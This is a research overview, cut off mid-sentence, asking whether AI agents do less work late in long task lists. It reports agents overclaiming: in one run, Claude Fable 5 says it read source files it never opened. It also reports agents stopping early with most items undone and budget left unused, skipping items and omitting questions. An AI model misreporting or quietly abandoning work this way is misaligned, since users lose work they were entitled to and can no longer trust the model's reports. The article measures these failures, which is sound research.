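# Do AI agents cut corners late in a long task list?

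## What does it mean to take shortcuts late in a list?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses its next action. People give agents long lists of similar jobs, such as files to review, invoices to code or records to correct, and expect the same care for each entry. An agent takes shortcuts late in a list when it does less on the later entries than it was asked to do, although it could have done the full work.

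Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, recorded a case with most of the features of a late-list shortcut. They planted four defects in a billing service's 100 source files, then gave agents the files and asked for a one-page brief on the service's security. One of the defects was that the service stored and returned full payment-card numbers. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 opened 41 files and wrote in its brief that it had read the full source. It mentioned none of the four defects, three of which were in files it had never opened.

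A token is a word fragment, the unit in which language models take in and produce text. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment, including its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its actions. The context window is the maximum size of the context. A language model can only produce text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a search. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as systems that work over many turns, call tools and adapt to intermediate results.

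The harness also sets the budget and controls what happens when the context fills up. A common method is compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business workflows, starts compaction at an estimated 200,000 tokens.

The whole billing service came to 17,381 tokens, and the smallest context window among the study's eight proprietary models held 500,000, so lack of room cannot explain the 59 unopened files. The case does not show whether those files came late, or in what sense of "late".

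### Four meanings of position

In the simplest sense, "late" means near the end of the prompt, the text the user provides at the start. Researchers can control an item's place there directly. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, put 2,000 short texts into one prompt, asked which of two labels was more common, and rearranged the same texts into seven orders, so that only place changed. They also read 222 reasoning traces behind wrong answers, and 72% of these mainly mentioned consecutive texts from the start and typically broke off within the first 200. A model may therefore do badly on a text at place 1,500 because it handles that region of the prompt poorly, or because it stopped going through the texts before reaching it.

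An agent with a folder of files has more freedom, so it can work through the items in a different order from any given in the prompt. It may open files by name, search many at once, or hand some to subagents, which are other agents it launches. In another run from Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 divided 221 files among six subagents working in parallel, so the last file in the folder could have been the first one a subagent read.

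Agents may also leave whatever looks hard or unimportant until last. In a review of 100 infrastructure files, Claude Fable 5 opened 78, and the other 22 all belonged to the monitoring, DNS, scaling and cost components. Those four components also come last in the agent's own list of what it had supposedly read. That may reflect the order of work or a ranking by importance, and the list alone doesn't show which. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on one AI safety researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, has the same ambiguity. It reports that the models tended to skip the trickier parts of large tasks, and to do so after a lot of work or near the end of the context window.

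Position can also mean the amount of text that comes before an item. An agent reading the billing service in order would have taken in roughly 8,500 tokens of source after fifty files. After fifty files from a set of 240 mathematical proofs in the same study, it would have taken in about 78,000, if the files were of equal length. With compaction, a higher item number no longer implies more preceding text, since item 60 may have less text before it than item 40 had.

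Finally, an item's position can be measured by its distance from the end of the list, the budget, or the context window. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, tested positions counted forward from the start and backward from the end. They found that models which can locate one fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens still fail to retrieve the last few items of a short list. For agents, the budget may matter more. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that knew their budget typically used all of it before answering, whether they had eight actions or sixteen. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as its context limit approached.

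If an agent works down a numbered list from top to bottom, with items of equal size and no compaction, all four senses change together, and a record of its runs cannot be used to tell them apart. "Position" on its own means an item's place in the list, counted from the start.

### Position is not list length

Most studies compare performance on lists of different lengths, which doesn't show whether agents do worse later in a given list. Liu and colleagues found that agents completed on average 90.4% of their local goals in the smallest workflows and 46.8% in the largest. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, found that performance declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that, and that the number of items mattered more than the amount of text. Both results could occur even if agents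 handled the first item in a long list as badly as the last.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that a small open model was more likely to get the same steps wrong when the task continued past them. The task was a chain of small sums, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Zhao built 100 chains of 48 steps, cut each one at step 24 to make a short version, and ran the model eight times on every version. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a repeat on fresh chains, steps 19 to 24 had the same position in both versions, but the failure rate on them, among runs with no earlier error, was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one.

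The model here is doing arithmetic without tools, and each step depends on the one before, whereas separate files in a list need not depend on each other. Zhao found a smaller drop, 3.6 percentage points, when the steps were independent. Any such comparison is also limited in what it can isolate, because distance from the end of the list is length minus position, so changing the length always changes at least one of the other two.

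Mixing lists of different lengths can make accuracy appear to fall with position even when it doesn't fall within any list. Suppose an agent gets 95% of items right in lists of 20 and 75% in lists of 100, and that its accuracy stays constant throughout each list. If we pool equal numbers of short and long lists, accuracy is 85% for items 1 to 20 and 75% for later items, because only the long lists have more than 20 items.

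### What counts as a shortcut

Five things can go wrong with a late item, and they leave different marks in the record of a run.

- The agent may give a wrong answer: it handled the item and reached a false result.
- It may spend less effort, measured in tool calls, lines read, checks made or reasoning tokens. In one run from Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened all 240 proof files but read only 57% of their lines. (It still found all three planted errors.)
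- It may skip the item and go on to others.
- It may stop early, ending the run with items undone and budget left. Liu and colleagues look for this by comparing the share of goals completed with the share of the tool-call allowance still unused.
- It may overclaim, reporting work that its own record shows it did not do.

Reduced effort, skipping and early stopping are shortcuts if the task called for the full work and the full work was feasible. The full work is not always feasible. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), each queue of office jobs contains one item that the agent cannot complete within the rules. For instance, one of five invoices has no contract, and the agent must suspend it. The agent should leave that item undone rather than force it through with a tool that the rules forbid.

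To call an error near the end of a list a shortcut, we need some sign in the record that the agent did less work there than it did earlier. Otherwise, the late item may have been harder, or the agent may have read it in full and misjudged it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof and restated the faulty step in corrected form, as if the file had contained the standard argument. Perhaps the model recognised a familiar proof instead of checking the one in front of it, which would be a kind of carelessness. But the model had only one file to review, so neither list length nor position can have caused the error.

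Overclaiming is separate from the shortcut it hides. An agent that stops after 41 files and reports that it read 41 has still cut the job short, but the user knows where to resume. Smyth and colleagues therefore sort incomplete reviews into admissions, which disclose the gap; omissions, which don't mention it; and overclaims, which deny it.

Older work often did not separate these outcomes. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) used "laziness" for both truncated answers and partial compliance. In one example, GPT-4o listed five challenges when the prompt asked for eight to ten. The test was small, and the models are now old. A single laziness score also would not show whether a model had stopped early or done less thorough work throughout.

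Agents can also misjudge when to end by running too long. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user complaints and found that 4.5% concerned agents that stopped before the task was complete, while 15.4% concerned agents that kept running without meaningful progress. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often either problem occurs per task.

### Accuracy by item and the chance of quitting

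Let a(k, n) be the probability that an agent handles item k correctly in a list of n items, counting a skipped or unreached item as a failure. The usual benchmark score is the average of a(k, n) over all k, so it doesn't show where in the list failures occur. For example, an agent that gets each of 100 items right with probability 0.7 scores 70%, and so does an agent that always gets the first 70 right and then stops. The first agent's user has to recheck every item, while the second agent's user only has to restart the job at item 71.

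Averaging over runs can also mislead. A third agent finishes the list perfectly in half its runs and quits after item 40 in the other half. It also scores 70%, and its a(k, 100) is 1 up to item 40 and 0.5 after that. This pattern doesn't occur in any single run.

To describe quitting, define the stopping hazard h(k) as the chance that the agent ends the run at item k, just after handling it, given that it got that far. An agent reaches item k only if it did not quit at any earlier item, so the chance of reaching it is a product:

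R(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k − 1))

With a constant hazard of 1%, an agent has a 91% chance of reaching item 10 (0.99 to the ninth power), 61% for item 50, 50% for item 70 and 37% for item 100. Adding up R(k), the chance of reaching item k, over all 100 items gives the average number done, about 63. Coverage, the share of required items that the agent actually handles, falls steadily with position even though an agent that reaches item 90 is no more likely to quit there than at item 5. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same arithmetic to failure instead of quitting, measuring task length by how long the work takes a human.

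If the agent skips no items, then a(k, n) = R(k) × q(k), where q(k) is its accuracy on item k when it reaches that item. With q fixed at 90% and the 1% hazard, accuracy falls from 90% on the first item to 33% on the hundredth, entirely because the agent is less likely to reach later items.

The share of runs that finish does not show how the hazard changes over the list either. Suppose an agent never quits before item 51 and has a 2% hazard per item from there on. It also reaches item 100 in 37% of runs, but it completes about 82 items on average instead of 63. Telling the two agents apart requires a record of where each run ended and why, since a run that exhausts its budget is not a quit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) faces an equivalent problem and treats runs that reach the time limit as censored, which is standard, because they show only that the agent had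 not ended the episode by then.

Pooling runs can mislead here too. If half of all runs have no chance of quitting and the other half have a constant 5% hazard, the pooled hazard starts at 2.5% and drops to about 0.4% by item 50, because most of the quitters have gone. Agents would seem to become less likely to quit as they go, even though the hazard in each run stayed constant. Zhao proves a version of this for the success curves that researchers fit to agents, showing that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce a curve that seems to imply a falling hazard. But mixing constant hazards cannot produce a rising one, so a pooled hazard that climbs towards the end of lists of equal length would be stronger evidence that the hazard rises within individual runs.

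a(k, n) might fall for three main reasons. The model may make less use of text in some parts of its context than in others (uneven attention). The growing record of earlier items, including any errors in it, may degrade the work on later ones (accumulated text). Training may also have left the model with a tendency to finish after a certain amount of work (learned stopping), as with the web agent in *Back to Basics* (2026), which was trained on short episodes and then ended longer tasks early.

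## Do answers get worse further down a list given in one prompt?

Accuracy by position is easiest to measure when a model has no tools and receives the whole list in one prompt, because the experimenter can move the same item from first place to last.

### Several problems in one response

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put two to twelve benchmark questions into one prompt and told 34 models to answer them one by one. Most were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, and the largest was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Each question appeared once in every position, so late questions were no harder on average than early ones.

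Accuracy was higher on earlier questions, and accuracy on later ones fell further as the prompts grew longer. The size of the drop depended heavily on how hard the questions were. On GSM8K, which contains school word problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.20% with one question per prompt and averaged 96.16% with three to twelve, so position can hardly have mattered. On AIME24, which contains hard competition problems, its score fell from 81.7% with one question per prompt to an average of 52.5% with two to five.

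Longer lists can also lower accuracy on the first question. The 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 54.2% of AIME24 problems when given one at a time. With five problems in a prompt, it averaged 5.75%, or 0.29 right answers per prompt. Even if every right answer was to the first question, accuracy on that question would be only 29%. So at least 25 points of the loss came from the length of the list rather than a question's position in it.

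On two easier competition sets, the same model gained few right answers per prompt when given more problems. The number of right answers per prompt is the model's accuracy multiplied by the number of problems.

| Problems in the prompt | MATH500 accuracy | Right answers per prompt | AMC23 accuracy | Right answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 0.9 | 87.5% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 83.7% | 2.5 | 68.3% | 2.1 |
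| 5 | 72.2% | 3.6 | 41.0% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 61.7% | 4.3 | 22.1% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 49.4% | 4.4 | 12.8% | 1.2 |

On MATH500, the model got almost no additional correct answers from the eighth and ninth problems in a prompt. On AMC23, it solved fewer problems in total when given nine at once than when given three.

### Running out of room

One possible cause is that the model runs out of tokens, because all the questions in a prompt share one limit on the length of the response. Suppose the limit is 32,000 tokens and a model uses 10,000 on each question. It finishes three, runs out partway through the fourth and never starts the fifth. The last two questions score zero, even though the model didn't reduce its effort. A less diligent model would leave tokens unused. It might use 5,000 on each of the first three questions and only 1,000 on the fourth, despite having 17,000 left when it started that question.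 The accuracy curves could look the same in both cases, so we need token counts for each question and a run with a higher limit to tell them apart.

Pan and colleagues split responses to AIME24 prompts by hand and counted the reasoning tokens for each question. The 7-billion-parameter model spent a large part of its tokens on the first question. DeepSeek-R1 and other models that held up better used fewer tokens on the first question when more questions followed. The researchers concluded that long reasoning on early questions leaves too little room for later ones.

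But raising the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens barely changed accuracy. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 16.5% to 16.2%, and a 32-billion-parameter model went from 52.5% to 52.8%. If lack of room had been the main problem, quadrupling the limit should have fixed many late answers. Some small models also repeated themselves endlessly, which a higher limit does not fix. For Light-R1-7B, endless repetition and cut-off responses together made up 48.9% of errors.

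DeepSeek-R1 rarely looped or hit the limit. Its most common failures were reasoning mistakes and question omission, in which the model leaves some questions out of its working and may answer only the first. Omitting questions without reaching the limit is the closest thing in these experiments to cutting corners late in a list, since the prompt explicitly asked for every answer.

Two further results suggest that a question's position in the list is not what matters most. Models did worse when the hard problems came first than when the easy ones did, so accuracy on a late question depends on what comes before it. Training also mattered. With nine MATH500 problems per prompt, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which was rewarded in training for short reasoning, scored 67.1%, while a model of the same size without that training scored 22.4%. Both scored 83.4% on single problems. All the models in this study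 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle many more problems before their accuracy drops.

### Hundreds of instructions

A prompt can also list instructions for a single piece of text, which the model does not have to follow in order. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, asks models to write a business report that includes a given list of 10 to 500 words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the results and reports that the best of 20 models included 68% of the words from a 500-word list, and that most errors on long lists were omissions.

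Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured the effect of position by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists. It peaked at 150 to 200 instructions, where models missed late instructions noticeably more often than early ones, and fell back towards 1 for the longest lists.

The ratio could return towards 1 even if the models still favoured early instructions, because a ratio can shrink while the gap between the error rates stays the same. A model that misses 5% of early instructions and 15% of late ones has a ratio of 3. If a longer list raises those rates to 50% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.2, but the gap is still 10 percentage points. Error rates for each third of the list would show whether the gap also shrank.

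Kutomanov also ran an experiment to separate several factors that usually increase together. Each instruction was a rule such as "lake -> stone", meaning that the model should replace every "lake" in a text with "stone". The text was a meaningless stream of common nouns, so the rules did not compete with one another and a program could check every replacement. Kutomanov sent 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. Kutomanov shuffled the rules and recorded the rule's position in the list and the word's position in the answer for each of 642,430 replacements.

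The analysis expresses each effect as a change in log-odds. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, and a drop of 1 in log-odds divides the odds by about 2.7. The effects below are each estimated with the others held fixed:

- **Place of the rule in the list.** The first eight rules did about equally well. Rules 65 to 128 did worse than the first by 1.05, which would turn a 95% success rate into about 87%. The loss grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time the rule's place doubled.
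- **Number of rules.** Each doubling cost 0.43, enough to turn 95% into about 93%, wherever in the list the rule stood.
- **Place of the word in the answer.** Success stayed level for a while, roughly 80 words for short texts and 600 for the longest. After that, each doubling of the word's position cost 2.67, which would turn 95% into about 57%.

For GPT-4o mini, then, how far the model had got through its output mattered much more than where a rule came in the list. When an agent checks fifty files against the same brief, the brief corresponds to the rules and the files correspond to the words the model rewrote, so a file's place in the sequence is more like a word's place in the output than a rule's place in the list.

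The large effect of position in the answer is probably due in part to the model losing track of the text or stopping early. In 995 of the 2,958 requests, the model skipped, merged or added lines so that the rest no longer matched, or it ended before the last line. The scoring counts every replacement after such a break as wrong, so some of the decline reflects R(k), the chance of reaching item k, rather than q(k), the accuracy on items the model reaches. The output limit does not explain these breaks, because Kutomanov only used tasks whose correct answer would fit. The risk of a break rose as the answer went on, but it did not depend on the number of rules once text length and the share of words to replace were held fixed.

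LongGenBench, an earlier benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, gives a more natural example of unfinished output. Models have to write long texts made of similar parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week or every day. Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the required parts when the target length was about 16,000 tokens and 66.2% when it was 32,000. The tasks also differed between the two versions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

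### Instructions about the end of the answer

Some instructions apply only when the model finishes, such as one to close with a particular phrase. Psychologists call remembering to do something later prospective memory. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) uses this idea to test o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each of 90 prompts asked for a piece of writing with one formatting constraint. Mittal then appended other work, such as a trivia question, one or more arithmetic problems or an article to summarise.

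Compliance fell by 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the added work. It fell most for constraints on the end of the response. When the added work was one arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and did not fall for the others. These figures come from six prompts per type of constraint, each run three times, so the individual numbers are rough.

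The failures suggest that the model often applied a constraint only to the first task, rather than neglecting whatever came last. Mittal inspected 187 responses in which the model got the extra task right but broke a constraint it had previously kept. In 44 of them, the model produced the required ending in the middle of the response and kept writing. One prompt asked for a rap song ending in "Peace!", with nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song correctly and wrote the summary underneath. Another 106 failures fell into two groups in which the model typically kept the format for the first task and dropped or changed it for the second.

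Those 106 cases could be a small example of standards slipping as a job goes on. They could also come from ambiguous prompts, because the prompt gave the constraint with the first task and a reasonable reader might apply it only to that task. One prompt asked for exactly three names for a dog as bullet points, then posed an arithmetic problem. The model gave three names, but the checker failed the response because the answer to the arithmetic problem also contained a list.

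Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt put the constraint under a prominent heading and repeated a reminder at the end. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do and could no longer apply the constraint to only the first task. We therefore can't attribute the whole increase to the reminder.

### Why did ten instructions show no effect of position?

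Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, did not find that models followed instructions less often further down a short list. They attached ten instructions, such as "answer with at least 50 words" or a ban on certain keywords, to each of 538 requests in shuffled order, then deleted some at random to make lists of two, four, six and eight. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of five open models, did follow a smaller share of instructions when the list was longer, 88% with two instructions and 66% with ten.

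The researchers then compared compliance by position, mainly to see whether models followed instructions in the middle less often, since models often do worse with facts in the middle of long prompts. They found no consistent relationship between position and compliance across the models, but they don't give figures for each position.

List length explains part of the difference between these results and those from longer lists. IFScale also shows little bias in short lists, and GPT-4o mini applied the first eight rules about equally well in Kutomanov's experiment. A list of ten items is probably too short to show an effect that becomes clear at a hundred.

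A null result across several models can also hide opposite biases in individual models. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Kutomanov describes, models had to write texts containing 3 to 20 given words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one Llama model included words from early in the list more often, while two other Llama models included later ones more often.

The amount of work each item takes seems to matter more than the number of items. Pan and colleagues found large losses with two to five hard problems but almost none for DeepSeek-R1 with up to twelve easy ones, so the count alone can't explain the losses. Five competition problems may take tens of thousands of tokens to solve, whereas ten formatting instructions apply to a single response of a few hundred words.

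Maths prompts and formatting prompts also differ in the order of work. A model normally answers the fifth maths problem fifth, but the tenth formatting instruction can apply to the first sentence of the response. Shuffling formatting instructions therefore changes the order in which the model reads them but hardly changes how much work it has done before following each one. If declines come mostly from accumulated work, we would expect a decline in the maths prompts but not in the formatting prompts.

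The fall from 88% to 66% is also partly due to conflict between instructions, which would not affect most lists of files. Elder and colleagues point out that instructions for a single text interfere with each other even when no two contradict outright. They gave a model pairs of instructions and counted how often it failed at least one of the two. The resulting conflict score rose from 0.24 for lists of two to 2.03 for lists of ten. Dividing by the number of other instructions in the list gives about 0.23 at every length, so the score rose because each instruction had more others to conflict with, not because the pairs became harder. The correlation between conflict and compliance was strong in lists of two (-0.79) and weaker in lists of ten (-0.37), so conflict accounts for only part of the decline. An agent checking fifty unrelated invoices does not have this problem, because getting one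 right does not make another harder.

### Batches of items to judge

The task most similar to an agent's file list is a batch of independent items that all need the same judgement, such as comments to moderate or exam answers to grade. Putting many of them in one prompt saves money because the instructions appear only once. Cheng, Kasai and Yu proposed this practice in 2023, and later studies found that accuracy depended on an item's place in the batch. In 2024, Lin and colleagues published BatchPrompt, a method meant to cancel this effect. It runs the same batch several times in different orders and takes a majority vote for each item, so that no item is always in a bad position.

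*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compared how five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged each item alone and in several random batches of 25. It used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers and giving star ratings to reviews. In one example, a model marked a student's correct answer as correct when it saw the answer alone, but as only partly correct in two of three random batches.

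Moving items to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harm and grading. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, altered at most 4% to 8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On star ratings, which were easy for the models, about 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

Ordinary accuracy checks hardly register this. Xie and Alanwar measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. For the five smaller models, batching changed it by between -0.033 and +0.010. The reason is that errors can move from one item to another without becoming more common. If two batches have yes-or-no error rates e₁ and e₂, and both get a share e₁₂ of the items wrong, the share of decisions that differ is

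e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

With 25% errors in each batch and 18% of items wrong in both, accuracy is identical and 14% of decisions differ.

In these batches, most of the loss of stability seems to happen by the seventh item, rather than gradually down the list. When the researchers kept an item in its place and reordered the others, 4.0% of decisions changed for items in first place, compared with between 9.9% and 11.8% for items in places 7, 13, 19 and 25. The first verdict is unusual because the model has not yet written any others. There was little sign of further decline towards the end. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a stable verdict can still be wrong.

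Batch size had a similar pattern. With five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of the model's decisions differed from those it made on single items. With fifty items, 12% to 23% differed, so most of the change came with the first few added items.

Neighbouring items in a batch can influence a verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already written for them. To separate the two effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it judged a target item and edited its context. Replacing the earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the target. Replacing the neighbours' texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. So the model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones, even though the items are unrelated.

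Voting over shuffled orders helps only to a limited extent. On harm and grading, a majority vote over three orders left 71% to 76% of the disagreements between two random batches. Nine orders, at nine times the cost of one, left 52% to 60%. Shuffling changes an item's place and the order of its neighbours, but the neighbours remain the same, so more shuffling can't remove their influence.

Another reason is that small influences flip many decisions. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as whether a hidden score passes a threshold. With the threshold at the median, the surrounding batch flips 4.5% of decisions if it accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, and 14.4% if it accounts for 10%. Flips grow roughly with the square root of the batch's share of the variation, so halving that share removes less than a third of them.

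Voting over completely new batches also changes each item's neighbours, but it does not restore the verdicts the model gives when it judges items alone. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. The single-item verdict is not always better. Where the two disagreed, the human label matched the batch majority more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

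## Do agents stop before they reach the end of a list?

After each tool result, an agent either makes another call or gives a final answer, which usually ends the run. Some agents give that answer with most of the list undone and most of their budget unused, and this happens more often when the job is bigger. In the most extreme cases, the agents quit near the beginning of the list rather than late in it.

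### Business tasks of five sizes

The most detailed evidence comes from SkillHorizon, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of business workflows. It simulates seven kinds of business: finance, equipment maintenance, social-media campaigns, travel and freight logistics, research reviews, document publishing and factory production. In each one, an agent uses tools to look up records and carry out operations, and the results persist as they would in a company's database. Each task consists of many similar pieces of work, called local goals, such as making a booking that the system accepts in logistics, or publishing a page and recording it correctly in a tracker in document publishing.

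When a run ends, a program checks the state of the environment. It counts the local goals the agent has met and checks whether the whole task meets every requirement, including those that connect its parts.

The researchers measured the size of a task by writing a rule-based program that completes it with the same tools, then counting the tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. They sorted 1,050 tasks into five bands, with upper limits of about 64,000, 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 and one million tokens. Document tasks have 6 to 10 pages in the smallest band and 52 to 105 in the largest. Logistics tasks have 16 bookings in the smallest band and 224 to 320 in the largest.

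The limit on tool calls grew with the task. If the program made R calls, A of which carried out business operations, the agent could make R + A/2 calls. This left some slack, since successful agents typically used about 1.1 times as many calls as the program. The program completed every task, so it was always possible to finish all the work.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each attempted all the tasks, for a total of 5,250 runs. After an agent submitted a final answer, it had to submit again to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task, so accidental endings are unlikely. However, the instructions allowed an agent to end an incomplete task if it explained what remained and why, and agents might stop less often without that permission.

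### Unfinished work and unused budget

Of the 2,826 unsuccessful runs, only 169 ran out of tool calls, while 2,558 ended when the agent submitted a final answer. The table's "early stops" are the runs in this second group where the agent had completed less than a quarter of the local goals and used less than half of its tool calls.

| Workload band (tokens) | Local goals completed | Early stops among failed final answers | Early stops among all runs |
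|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 90.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 80.0% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256K | 71.0% | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 57.5% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 46.8% | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The last column better shows how often a user would meet the problem, because the 54.0% leaves out successful runs. Both columns are slightly too low or imprecise, since the researchers lacked one of the two measurements for about 4% of failed final answers. The exact cut-off for the unused allowance matters little. In the largest band, the share among failed final answers is 58.9% with a cut-off of 40% and 47.5% with a cut-off of 60%, instead of the 50% used here.

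A larger allowance of calls also helped less on large tasks, and it cannot help an agent that has already stopped. In runs where the environment had rejected some of the agent's work, completion rose from 61.0% after R calls to 88.6% after the full allowance in the smallest band, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% in the largest.

None of this shows that agents become more likely to quit as they work down a list. Suppose an agent always has a 2% chance of quitting after each page. With 8 pages, it finishes less than a quarter of them only if it quits after the first, which happens in 2% of runs. With 80 pages, it finishes less than a quarter if it quits after any of the first 19, which happens in 32% of runs (1 − 0.98¹⁹). If it spends its tool calls evenly, all of these runs count as early stops. A constant chance of quitting can therefore produce an increase nearly as large as the one in the last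 column.

### Grok and Gemini on the same bookings

Grok and Gemini did almost equally well on small tasks, but Gemini did much worse on large ones. Between the smallest and largest bands, the share of local goals completed fell from 95.5% to 73.4% for Grok and from 92.3% to 21.3% for Gemini. When Gemini submitted a failed final answer in the largest band, it had completed a median of 1.2% of its goals and left a median of 96.1% of its allowance unused.

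The contrast is clearest in the logistics tasks. The numbers of completed bookings below are approximate because each is the average share completed multiplied by the number of bookings in a task.

| Workload band (tokens) | Bookings per task | Completed by Grok 4.6 | Completed by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 16 | 16 (100.0%) | 15 (96.7%) |
| 128K | 32 | 32 (99.1%) | 28 (88.5%) |
| 256K | 60–70 | 60–70 (100.0%) | 34–40 (57.1%) |
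| 512K | 120–144 | 120–144 (99.7%) | 2–3 (2.0%) |
| 1M | 224–320 | 200–285 (89.2%) | 1 (0.4%) |

Gemini completed about 28 bookings when the task had 32, but only about one when it had more than 200. Unless something else prevented it from completing the large tasks, it must have been much more likely to quit in the first few bookings of those tasks than in the first few of the 32-booking task. If its chance of quitting depended only on how many bookings it had already made, it would have completed at least as many on average in the large tasks as in the small one.

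Harder bookings are one possibility, because routes had four legs in the smallest tasks and eight in the largest. But the rule-based program needed roughly eight or nine operations per booking at both sizes, so the work per booking didn't grow much. Another possibility is that Gemini kept trying and the environment kept rejecting its work. The unused allowance makes that unlikely as a general explanation. Across all seven environments, the researchers could trace a rejected operation to a particular goal in only 92 of Gemini's 210 runs in the largest band. Seventeen of the 210 runs succeeded, so at least 101 failed without a rejection of this kind. (The count leaves out some rejections for which the records were incomplete.)

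Perhaps the size of the job made Gemini less inclined to finish it, or led it to treat a small sample as an acceptable result. We can't tell which from the completion figures, but either way, list length would have an effect from the first item.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), an analysis of 23,392 agent runs, reports a similar pattern. The share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% in short tasks to 25% in very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. The subtask's position can't explain the increase, because it comes first in both short and long tasks. However, these figures don't separate runs the agent chose to end from runs that ended for other reasons, and the first subtask may be harder in long tasks.

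Grok's results show that a current model can keep going in the same harness. In one successful run, it completed all 256 bookings after 3,571 attempted tool calls, 170 of which produced errors. It also completed every document task in every band. But persistence was not enough in the largest research tasks, which require the agent to combine evidence over several rounds. Grok completed only 22.3% of its goals in those tasks.

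### Eleven pages out of 81

GPT-5.6 Sol usually got further than Gemini before it stopped. In the largest band, 48.1% of its failed final answers were early stops, compared with 83.0% of Gemini's. In one run, it completed 11 of the 81 pages in a document task, using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls, and submitted a final answer. When the harness prompted it to confirm that it was sure, it submitted again without making another tool call, leaving 90% of its permitted calls unused.

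The agent had enough budget to finish. It had used about 16 calls per page, and at that rate 81 pages would take roughly 1,270 calls. It also had enough room in its context, which had not filled enough to trigger compaction. And a language model could do the task in this harness, since Grok completed all 30 of the largest document tasks. The run therefore counts as a shortcut.

Most of the 70 missing pages probably belonged later in the task than the 11 the agent finished. Pages in these tasks come in stages, and most need information from pages in the stage before, so an agent has to publish the early stages first.

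Agents can also abandon one goal and continue with others. After the environment rejected an agent's work on a goal, the agent eventually got it accepted 88.7% of the time in the smallest band and 74.1% in the largest. The share of rejected goals that the agent never checked again rose from 5.4% to 10.1%. That share includes goals the agent abandoned by ending the run, so it overlaps with early stopping.

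Most unsolved goals stayed unsolved because agents did not keep trying. The researchers followed each rejected goal for up to seven further checks. In the largest band, 24.7% of goals never passed and had fewer than seven of these checks, while 2.3% failed all seven.

### The same model in a different harness

How often a model finishes also depends on the software it runs in. Liu and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 finance tasks, ten from each band, in Codex, OpenAI's agent harness. They kept the tool allowances and reasoning setting the same.

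| Harness | Successful | Failed final answer | Allowance exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harness | 9 (18%) | 38 | 3 |
| Codex | 42 (84%) | 8 | 0 |

This is a very large difference for an unchanged model, and it means that a low score in one harness is not a fixed property of the model. But the comparison can't tell us which feature of Codex helped, because several things changed together:

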